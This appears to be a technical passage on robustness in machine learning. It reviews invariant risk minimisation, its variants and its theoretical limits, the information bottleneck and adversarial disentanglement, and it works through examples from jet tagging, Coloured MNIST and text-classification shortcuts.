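Labels are rarely scarce for anyone with a simulator, so Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, asked whether pretraining should use them. On 100 million simulated jets of ten types, they trained networks to classify the jets, generate new ones, fill in the 40% of particles hidden from the network, or do some combination of these. They then fine-tuned each network to identify top jets, at three model sizes from about 100,000 to 51 million parameters.

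When fine-tuning used all 1.2 million labelled jets, pretraining as a classifier gave the best result at every model size. With 10,000 labelled jets, combining classification with filling in hidden particles was always best. Learning to generate jets did not help, and on its own it did no better than starting from scratch. For the smallest model, Elsharkawy and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data from 100,000 to 100 million jets. When fine-tuning used all the labels, performance rose with more pretraining data, more than twice as steeply for the classifier as for the next-best option. With 10,000 labels, more pretraining data made almost no difference on average.

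These results weaken the case for using self-supervised pretraining to improve accuracy, at least where simulated labels are plentiful. They don't settle whether it helps a network ignore nuisance factors. The comparison included no contrastive objective, and the jets for both pretraining and fine-tuning came from Pythia and the same fast detector simulation, so learning Pythia's peculiarities would not have lowered a network's measured accuracy.

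## Invariant risk minimisation

When every training jet comes from Pythia, nothing in the data distinguishes Pythia's peculiarities from the physics. If the jets come from both Pythia and Herwig, and we know which generator produced each one, we can at least check which features predict the label in the same way in both samples. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this check into a training objective. It needs each example's label and environment (here, the generator), but no recorded nuisance values or paired examples.

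*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. A network trained on the pooled photographs can learn to treat a green background as a sign of a cow, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The difference between the two percentages is evidence that the link between background and label is unstable, but researchers usually shuffle the data together before training, which removes this evidence.

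### The two-level problem

Let $\Phi$ be the function that computes the representation, $w$ the predictor that uses it, and $L_e$ the average loss in environment $e$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the data. IRM adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

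The same predictor must be the best possible in every environment. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore means

$$\operatorname{mean}[Y \mid Z=z, E=e] = \operatorname{mean}[Y \mid Z=z, E=e']$$

for every value $z$ that occurs in both environments. With yes-or-no labels this is predictive invariance. With numerical labels it is weaker, because only the averages have to agree.

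The constraint applies only to values of $\Phi$ that occur in both environments, so $\Phi$ can satisfy it trivially by giving Pythia jets and Herwig jets entirely different values. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument that IRM can improve on ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example in which feature $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and feature $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. $X_1$ has variance $s$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Only $s$ differs between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues set $s$ to 10 and 20, but 1 and 4 give simpler numbers.

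Since $Y$ has variance $2s$ and $X_2$ has variance $2s+1$, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $2s/(2s+1)$. With both features, the coefficients are $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$.

| Features used | Coefficients at s = 1 | Coefficients at s = 4 | Mean squared error (s = 1, s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| X2 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.67, 0.89 |
| Both | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/5, 4/5 | 0.5, 0.8 |

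Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it also has the largest error, so ERM does not choose it. With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM gives $\tfrac{2}{7}X_1 + \tfrac{5}{7}X_2$, with errors of 0.59 and 0.84. In a new environment with $s=1$, where the noise in $X_2$ has variance 100 instead of 1, this predictor's error is about 51, while the error of $X_1$ alone is still 1.

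Weighting the environments differently doesn't solve this, because the coefficient on $X_2$ stays between 1/2 and 4/5 whatever the weights. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that training for the worst environment is equivalent to such a weighting under standard conditions, so it fails too. An adversary that enforces marginal invariance would even penalise the reliable feature, $X_1$, because its variance is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, looks for features whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It would also reject $X_1$, because the errors have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

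### The practical version, IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem directly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They first considered penalising the distance between $w$ and the best predictor for each environment, but this fails in the linear example. If the representation contains a tiny amount of $X_2$, the best predictor gives it a huge weight to compensate, so the distance jumps instead of shrinking smoothly as $X_2$ disappears. They therefore penalise the slope of the loss, which is zero when $w$ is optimal and changes smoothly.

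They also fix $w$ at the number 1, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling, and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ L_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw two batches from each environment and compute the predictions and their loss.
2. In each batch, compute how the loss would change if one multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above 1.
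3. Multiply the two results from the same environment. Squaring a single noisy estimate would on average make the penalty too large, and using two independent batches avoids this.
4. Add $\lambda$ times these products to the loss and update $\Phi$.

For squared error with a factor of 1/2, the derivative is $\operatorname{mean}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi]$. For the ERM solution of the linear example it is 0.31 at $s=1$ and $-0.31$ at $s=4$. In the first environment, smaller predictions would lower the loss, and in the second larger ones would. For any linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the derivative is

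$$s\,[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)] + b^2.$$

It can be zero at two different values of $s$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero. Then $b=0$, and $a$ is either 0 or 1. Since $a=1$ has the lower loss, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the right answer, and two environments are enough.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, in a test that became known as Coloured MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but swapped the colour for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

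The flipped labels make colour the better predictor in training. A classifier that uses only the shape can be right 75% of the time, while one that uses only the colour is right 80% or 90% of the time. On the test images, the colour-only classifier is right 10% of the time.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
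| Best possible classifier that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

These scores make IRMv1 look better than it is. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original experiment chose the settings for IRMv1 by comparing accuracies that included the test environment, and set those for ERM arbitrarily. They repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and squared error as the loss. IRMv1 still generally had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the network with the best training objective, which a user without test data would probably choose, did clearly worse on the test images than a predictor that always outputs zero.

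### What a grouping can reveal

IRM uses environments instead of a list of nuisances. Nobody has to name the background colour or $X_2$, but the feature's relation to the label must differ between the environments. If both environments in the linear example had $s=1$, the regression on both features would have coefficients of 1/2 and 1/2 in each, and IRM would choose it, as ERM does. With noise of variance 100 in $X_2$, the error of this regression would rise from 0.5 to about 25.

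IRM can't detect an error that Pythia and Herwig share, for the same reason. It also allows a feature's distribution to differ between the programs if the feature's relation to the label stays the same, whereas an adversary that enforces marginal invariance does not. But the relation between the number of particles in a jet and the label does differ between Pythia and Herwig, so IRM would discourage a quark–gluon tagger from using that number, which is its best feature.

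How the data are grouped also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. IRM takes the groups as given, although some other methods try to infer suitable groups from pooled data.

### How many environments are enough

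The original guarantee applies to linear models. It assumes that the label is a linear function of some stable hidden features plus independent noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features from which one can recover the stable ones. Let the input have $d$ dimensions, and let the representation be linear with rank $r$, the number of independent directions it keeps. If it supports one optimal predictor across more than

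$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different environments, it does so in all environments. For $d=100$ and $r=50$, that means more than 52 environments, and for $r=10$, more than 100.

Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic. In one of their simulations, which had ten stable features, ten unstable features and only three environments, IRMv1 recovered the coefficients far more accurately than ERM in most set-ups. They had no corresponding theorem for non-linear models.

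Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold for classification. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each class has the same share in every environment. The stable and spurious features are normally distributed, with means $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_e$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ respectively. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The input is an invertible function of these features, and the amount of data is unlimited. Let $m$ be the number of training environments and $d_s$ the number of spurious dimensions.

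If everything is linear and $m > d_s$, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful solution that meets IRM's constraint does not use the spurious features. If $m \le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some solution meets the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Even perfect optimisation of the IRM objective then gives the wrong solution.

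An example with two simulators and two spurious features shows why. Suppose the features have means 2 and 1 for signal jets in simulator A, and 1 and 2 in simulator B. For background jets the means have the opposite sign, and the noise always has variance 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the simulators, but their sum has mean 3 for signal jets in both, so IRM allows a classifier to use it. With equal numbers of signal and background jets, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1. If the spurious features' means for signal jets are $-1$ and 0 in nature, the classifier that uses the sum is right only 24% of the time there, while the one that uses the stable feature remains at 84%.

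Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version. When $m \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, one can find a combination of spurious features whose mean, divided by its variance, has the same value $\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. A predictor that uses only this combination meets the constraint. It makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where

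$$\sigma_e \tilde\mu > \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c},$$

provided that the classes aren't too unbalanced. In other words, the combined spurious features must separate the classes better than the stable ones.

In this model, running one simulator at hundreds of settings wouldn't do much to help physicists get past the threshold. If changing one parameter moves the means along a straight line, any combination of features that the parameter doesn't affect keeps the same relation to the label at every setting. Hundreds of values of $\alpha_s$ would therefore not expose a fault in the string model that has the same effect at all of them.

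Kamath and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for environments that belong to one family with adjustable parameters. Almost any two environments are enough to identify all the family's invariances if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that their values on a small range determine them everywhere. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so accidental agreements like the sum above have almost no chance of occurring. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even an infinite range of environments may not be enough. The theorem applies only within the family, so it could cover a simulator parameter with a value outside the training range, but not a structural difference.

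For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor whose representation depends on where the input falls. They draw a region around the mean of each training environment that contains nearly all of its examples. The representation contains only the stable features inside these regions and all the features outside them, as under ERM. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of radius, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside, so the penalty is almost zero. If the mean of a new environment is far enough away, nearly all its examples fall outside, and the predictor makes the same decisions as ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, the predictor is wrong on almost every example.

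The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Even so, it means that a very low IRM objective is not evidence of invariance far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training environments that roughly cover all possible environments, and they expect ERM to do about as well in that case.

### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

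The penalty in IRMv1 is weaker than the constraint it replaces. IRM requires that no other function of the representation would do better in any environment, but IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would help. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether non-invariant predictors could pass this check, and Kamath and colleagues showed that they can.

A simplified version of Coloured MNIST replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour bit differs from it in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

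| Predictor | Size of output, bits agree | Size of output, bits disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first three rows the sign of the output follows the shape, so these predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence. The IRMv1 predictor depends on colour even more than the ERM predictor does, but its penalty is zero. In the first environment the correct average label is 0.95 when the bits agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The IRMv1 predictor is slightly overconfident when they agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the single derivative. The same happens in the second environment.

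Adding environments doesn't solve this as long as colour differs from the label in less than 28% of cases in each of them. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't either, and only brings the solution closer to the third row. In experiments with real neural networks and coloured digits, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

Sampling noise causes the opposite problem. Kamath and colleagues took an example with three environments where the exact probabilities led to the right predictor, and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. With an infinite $\lambda$, IRMv1 then chose the predictor that always outputs zero. The best $\lambda$ is therefore an intermediate value, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

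Even the exact version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which two features predict the label equally well per unit, but the second varies more in some environments than in others. If the second feature varies a lot in all the training environments, a predictor that uses it has the lower training loss, so IRM selects it. In environments where that feature varies less, it is less informative about the label, and the first feature would have been safer.

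### When IRM needs more data than ERM

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need. The answer depends on how the environments differ.

Under *covariate shift*, the environments have different inputs but the same relation between the full input and the label. ERM and IRM then need similar amounts of data and approach the same solution as the data grow, and neither is clearly better. But in the models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM stays wrong even with unlimited data if a hidden factor influences both the label and a feature, or if a feature is an effect of the label, like $X_2$.

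To analyse IRM with limited data, they require the penalty to be below a small value $\epsilon$ instead of exactly zero. For a finite set of $|H|$ candidate predictors, a sufficient number of examples is

$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ limits the size of the derivative in the penalty and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The distance from the ideal predictor is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving this limit requires an $\epsilon$ four times smaller and 16 times as many examples.

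The result covers polynomial models as well as linear ones, but the required number of environments grows as $n^p$ for $n$ input dimensions and degree $p$. Ten dimensions and degree two require on the order of 100 environments. The result is compatible with the negative result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because a low-degree polynomial is far less able to treat unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones.

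Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Coloured MNIST. In three of them, colour was related to the label through a hidden factor, as an effect of the label, or in both ways. IRM generalised much better than ERM on these three, and ERM did badly however many images it was trained on. On the fourth, which had a covariate shift, neither method was consistently better.

Particles produce jets, so tagging infers a cause from its effect and resembles the cases where IRM has an advantage. But the meaning of a tagger's score depends on the class proportions, so physicists would have to use the same proportions in all their simulated samples and then correct for the different proportions in real data.

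### Variants and the faults they address

Several variants replace the part of IRM or IRMv1 that causes a particular difficulty. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) addresses the difficulty of optimisation. It keeps the requirement that one classifier be optimal in every environment, but looks for that classifier through a game instead of solving the two-level problem directly. Better optimisation can't help when there are too few environments, because the misleading solutions also meet the requirement.

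*Risk extrapolation* (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the losses across environments, as Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it. It aims to make the whole distribution of the label given the representation invariant, while IRM constrains only its average. In the two-bit example, this penalty distinguishes the invariant predictor, whose losses are equal, from the false solution of IRMv1. But the false solution's losses are 0.151 and 0.167, so their variance is only about 0.00007. If the objective is the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the variance, $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 300 before the invariant predictor scores better.

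Equal losses can also be the wrong goal. In the linear example, the predictor that uses only $X_1$ has errors of 1 and 4, because $Y$ is noisier in the second environment. The ERM solution has errors of 0.59 and 0.84, so the variance penalty would favour the spurious feature. The same problem would arise with Pythia and Herwig, because quark and gluon jets are harder to separate in Herwig.

Another variant combines IRM with an *information bottleneck*, a pressure to keep as little information in the representation as the task allows. IRM's original guarantees were mainly for regression. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), this later variant provides guarantees for classification under more specific assumptions. If the stable features already determine the label, compression can remove a spurious feature that adds nothing to the prediction.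 Compression offers less protection in the two-simulator example, where the sum of spurious features predicts the label better than the stable feature does.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend each of their negative results to V-REx and several similar objectives. Changing the penalty doesn't supply the missing environments.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on text, where they could control how a shortcut arises. They used Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film descriptions (thriller or romance). A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into a vector and stayed fixed, so ERM and IRMv1 each trained only a single linear layer on those vectors. For each dataset, they created three kinds of shortcut.

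- *Label-generated*: they inserted a neutral word that depends on the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- *Confounding*: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresented that variable in 1% or 10% of cases.
- *Selection*: they inserted nothing, but kept mostly texts in which an existing feature, the star rating or the length, matched the label. The matching share was 70% or 90%.

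In the test data, the shortcut always pointed the wrong way. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM, then of IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate. Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the strength of the shortcut differed between the environments. Even a small difference helped, and larger ones tended to help more. When there was no difference, IRMv1 had no more information about the shortcut than ERM.

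They used $\lambda=100$ for these results after trying 50, 75, 100 and 125 and comparing accuracy on the test condition where the shortcut was reversed. The original Coloured MNIST experiment had the same weakness, although for label-generated and selection shortcuts IRMv1 beat ERM at almost every value they tried. For confounding, ERM was more accurate than IRMv1 at all four values of $\lambda$, on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. This contradicts the main results and the paper's description of IRMv1 as consistently better. The evidence on confounding is therefore much weaker than the table suggests.

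Grunenwald and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment on short biographies, with profession as the label and gender as the shortcut. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1 ($\lambda=1000$), and accuracy improved on every pair. The hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, reached 47%, which is below chance.

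The penalty weight mattered most in an experiment on film reviews. Researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the name pointed to the wrong sentiment.

| Training | Overall test accuracy | Points lost on negative reviews | Points lost on positive reviews |
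|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The average loss was smallest at $\lambda=100$, but only because the misleading name now made positive reviews easier to classify, which partly offset the loss on negative reviews. The model was therefore still using the name. The $\lambda$ with the highest overall accuracy rose from 10 when the names appeared in 10% of the training reviews to 25 to 50 when they appeared in 25%.

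In all these experiments, the researchers chose a shortcut and built two environments that differed in its strength. Results with natural groupings are less favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study of logical inference between sentences by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when they were built to differ in a known bias. They also cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, where IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in a broad comparison, also questioned whether IRM improves on ERM. Pythia and Herwig resemble the genres more than the constructed environments, because nobody designed their differences to expose the features that fail on real jets.

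## Learning without nuisance or environment labels

IRM needs a label saying which environment each example came from. These labels are often missing, because someone merged the data long ago or the conditions changed without anyone noticing. Several methods try to use only inputs and target labels. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that these don't generally contain enough information to separate stable features from spurious ones. A method that succeeds without environment labels must therefore rely on some other assumption, and it can fail where that assumption is false.

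### Two worlds with the same data

Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two label values are equally common, the features are independent given the label, and half the data come from each of two environments. In world A, $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In world B, $X_2$ agrees in 85% of cases in both environments, while $X_1$ agrees in 80% in one and 70% in the other. The stable feature is therefore $X_1$ in world A and $X_2$ in world B.

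| Data | Both features agree with the label | Only X1 agrees | Only X2 agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| World A, environment 2 | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| World B, environment 1 | 68% | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| World B, environment 2 | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Either world, pooled | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The pooled data are the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell the worlds apart, however much pooled data it has. Suppose that after training, the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of cases. A classifier that follows $X_1$ is then right 75% of the time in world A but 10% in world B, while one that follows $X_2$ is right 10% of the time in A and 85% in B. With environment labels, IRM can find the stable feature in either world.

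The general theorem treats the direct causes of the label as the invariant features. For any pooled distribution that includes spurious features, it states, some other process generates exactly the same distribution but has at least one of those spurious features among its invariant ones. With one stable feature $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$, the proof simply reverses their roles. Draw $X_s$ first, then the label from its observed distribution given $X_s$, then $X_v$ from its observed distribution given both:

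$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

This is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any data. In the new process, $X_s$ causes the label, and the pooled data are consistent with that.

In jet tagging, the label causes the features, but the problem is the same. If someone merges Pythia and Herwig jets and loses the record of which program produced each jet, no one can tell from the jets and their labels which features had the same relation to the label in both programs. Physicists rarely lose that record. More often, they have jets from only one program, so there is no hidden grouping to recover.

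### The information bottleneck

One possible assumption is that anything the label doesn't require is a nuisance. This is the idea behind the information bottleneck, the pressure to compress that one variant of IRM borrows. Recall that Achille and Soatto call a representation sufficient if it has lost no information about the label. They call it *minimal* if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the input. To find one, they minimise

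$$H(Y \mid Z) + \beta\, I(Z;X).$$

An ordinary classification loss already reduces the first term. The second term penalises all information about the input, relevant or not. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the representation at the minimum is both sufficient and minimal.

Now let $N$ be any nuisance that is independent of the label and affects the representation only through the input. Achille and Soatto prove that every sufficient representation then satisfies

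$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y).$$

If the input contains one bit of information about the label and the representation contains five bits about the input, at most four of those bits can be about nuisances, and none can if the representation contains only one bit. The bound covers all nuisances together, including those nobody has listed. It is nearly tight, because some nuisance always comes within $H(Y \mid X)$ of it.

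One can derive the bound in two steps. Because $Z$ depends on the label and the nuisance only through $X$,

$$I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y \mid N).$$

And if $N$ is independent of the label, then $I(Z;Y \mid N)$ is at least $I(Z;Y)$, which equals $I(X;Y)$ for a sufficient representation. Only this last step uses the independence. Without it, $I(Z;Y \mid N)$ can be lower by as much as $I(Y;N)$, and the bound becomes

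$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y) + I(Y;N).$$

Even a minimal representation may contain as much information about the nuisance as the nuisance contains about the label. Spurious features predict the label in training, so the bottleneck need not discard them.

In the two-world example, the label in the pooled data is positive in 94% of cases when both features are positive, 65% when only $X_2$ is, 35% when only $X_1$ is and 6% when neither is. Because these probabilities differ, a sufficient representation has to keep both features. Compressing further doesn't solve the problem. If the representation can hold only one yes-or-no value, $X_2$ preserves the most information about the label, 0.39 bits compared with 0.19 for $X_1$. But $X_2$ is the right feature to keep only in world B, and the wrong one in world A.

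The bottleneck is better suited to nuisances like pileup, provided that pileup is equally common in signal and background jets. Like contrastive pretraining, the bottleneck can't address a fault that is the same in every training jet, because $I(Z;N)$ is then zero for every representation.

Achille and Soatto also argue that ordinary networks already do some of this compression. Pooling layers and random noise limit how much information passes from one layer to the next, and if the later layer is still sufficient, it is less sensitive to nuisances. This may explain part of the robustness of deep networks, but it again assumes that the nuisances are independent of the label.

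### Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance

The bottleneck loss is difficult to optimise in practice, as Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, point out. An earlier method by some of the same researchers keeps the irrelevant information but stores it separately. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, train five networks together:

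- An encoder turns the input into two vectors, $e_1$ and $e_2$.
- A predictor estimates the label from $e_1$ alone.
- A decoder reconstructs the input from $e_2$ and a noisy copy of $e_1$, in which dropout sets random entries to zero.
- Two adversaries, called disentanglers, try to predict $e_2$ from $e_1$ and $e_1$ from $e_2$.

The first three networks minimise, and the disentanglers maximise,

$$\alpha L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_{\text{dec}} - \gamma\,(L_{1 \to 2} + L_{2 \to 1}),$$

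where the last two losses are the disentanglers' mean squared errors. Jaiswal and colleagues set $\alpha=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$ for every dataset, and updated the disentanglers five times for each update of the other networks.

Without the noise, the encoder could put everything into $e_1$ and leave $e_2$ empty. The noise makes $e_1$ unreliable for reconstruction, so details used only for reconstruction tend to move to $e_2$. The disentanglers discourage the encoder from storing the same information in both. The balance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters because giving reconstruction too much weight moves information about the label to $e_2$ as well.

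In a test on photographs of 38 people under five kinds of lighting, the method identified the person in 95% of cases. The best competing method, which used lighting labels in training, reached 89%. A classifier could predict the lighting from $e_1$ with 24% accuracy, close to the 20% expected from guessing, compared with 57% from the competing method's representation. It could predict the lighting from $e_2$ with 89% accuracy, so the lighting information had gone into $e_2$ as intended.

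Another experiment is closer to the problem of unlisted nuisances. Jaiswal and colleagues trained on handwritten digits at five angles between −45° and 45°, then tested on larger rotations and on digits with thinner or thicker strokes. They had not altered stroke thickness in training. For comparison, they trained a network with an adversary that used the rotation labels.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversary with rotation labels | Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance |
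|---|---|---|---|
| Angles used in training | 97.4% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| Rotated by 55° | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Rotated by 65° | 67.4% | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Thinner strokes | 87.2% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Much thicker strokes | 53.4% | 51.9% | 60.6% |

The adversary with rotation labels did worse than the ordinary network at every stroke thickness tested. Removing a listed nuisance apparently made the network more sensitive to an unlisted one. The method without labels did better than both, although its margin over the ordinary network was small for thin strokes.

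But the rotations in these digit experiments were random, so the nuisance was never linked to the label. In the two-world example, both features help to predict the label, and the prediction loss has a thousand times the weight of the reconstruction loss, so both features should end up in $e_1$. Jaiswal and colleagues say that the method isn't guaranteed to work where fairness is the goal. In the successor paper, *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) state that methods without nuisance labels can discard only factors uncorrelated with the target. For known factors that do correlate with it, such as gender in income data, they add an adversary that requires labels for those factors.

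*Discovery and Separation of Features* replaces the dropout with a direct measure of how much information the predictive vector contains. This worked better on the rotated digits. A classifier recovered the angle from the predictive vector with 20.0% accuracy, which is chance level, compared with 33.8% for the 2018 method. Accuracy in classifying digits rotated by 65° rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. But the paper also notes that, without annotations, nothing distinguishes a biased predictive factor from a legitimate one.

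Supplying a little information about the nuisances can help. Zhu and colleagues' method learns from pairs of images that differ in a known number $k$ of factors. It compares the two representations entry by entry, treats the $k$ entries that differ most as the changed factors, and swaps the other nuisance entries between the two. If it has separated the factors correctly, the reconstructed images should stay the same. On a coloured-digit benchmark, worst-case accuracy was 66% for an ordinary network, 74% for Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance and 90% for Zhu and colleagues' method. But on two other benchmarks, Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance had a lower worst-case accuracy than the ordinary network (95.2% against 96.9%, and 83.0% against 87.9%).

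### Inferring environments from a model's errors

*Environment inference* relies on nearly the opposite assumption from the bottleneck, namely that an ordinary model has learned mainly the spurious feature. It uses that model's errors to find groups of examples in which the feature behaves differently. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) presents a version called EIIL.

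1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, its degree of membership in environment 1. Its membership in environment 2 is $1-q_i$. Adjust all these numbers by gradient steps to make the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
3. Freeze the grouping and train a new model from scratch, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

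Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only a binary spurious feature, the most damaging grouping puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label into one environment and the rest into the other. Suppose the reference model for the pooled two-world data uses only $X_2$. Environment 1 then contains the 85% of examples where $X_2$ agrees with the label, and environment 2 contains the other 15%. $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of the examples in each environment (63.75 out of 85, and 11.25 out of 15). IRM therefore relies on $X_1$, because its relationship to the label is the same in both environments, while that of $X_2$ reverses completely.

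This is the right choice for Coloured MNIST because the ordinary model learns mostly colour. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, against 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM with the original environment labels. The inferred environments may be more useful than the original ones, because colour always predicts the label correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, whereas in the original environments it is correct 80% or 90% of the time. The accuracies of EIIL and IRM varied by two to three points between runs, so EIIL's advantage is uncertain.

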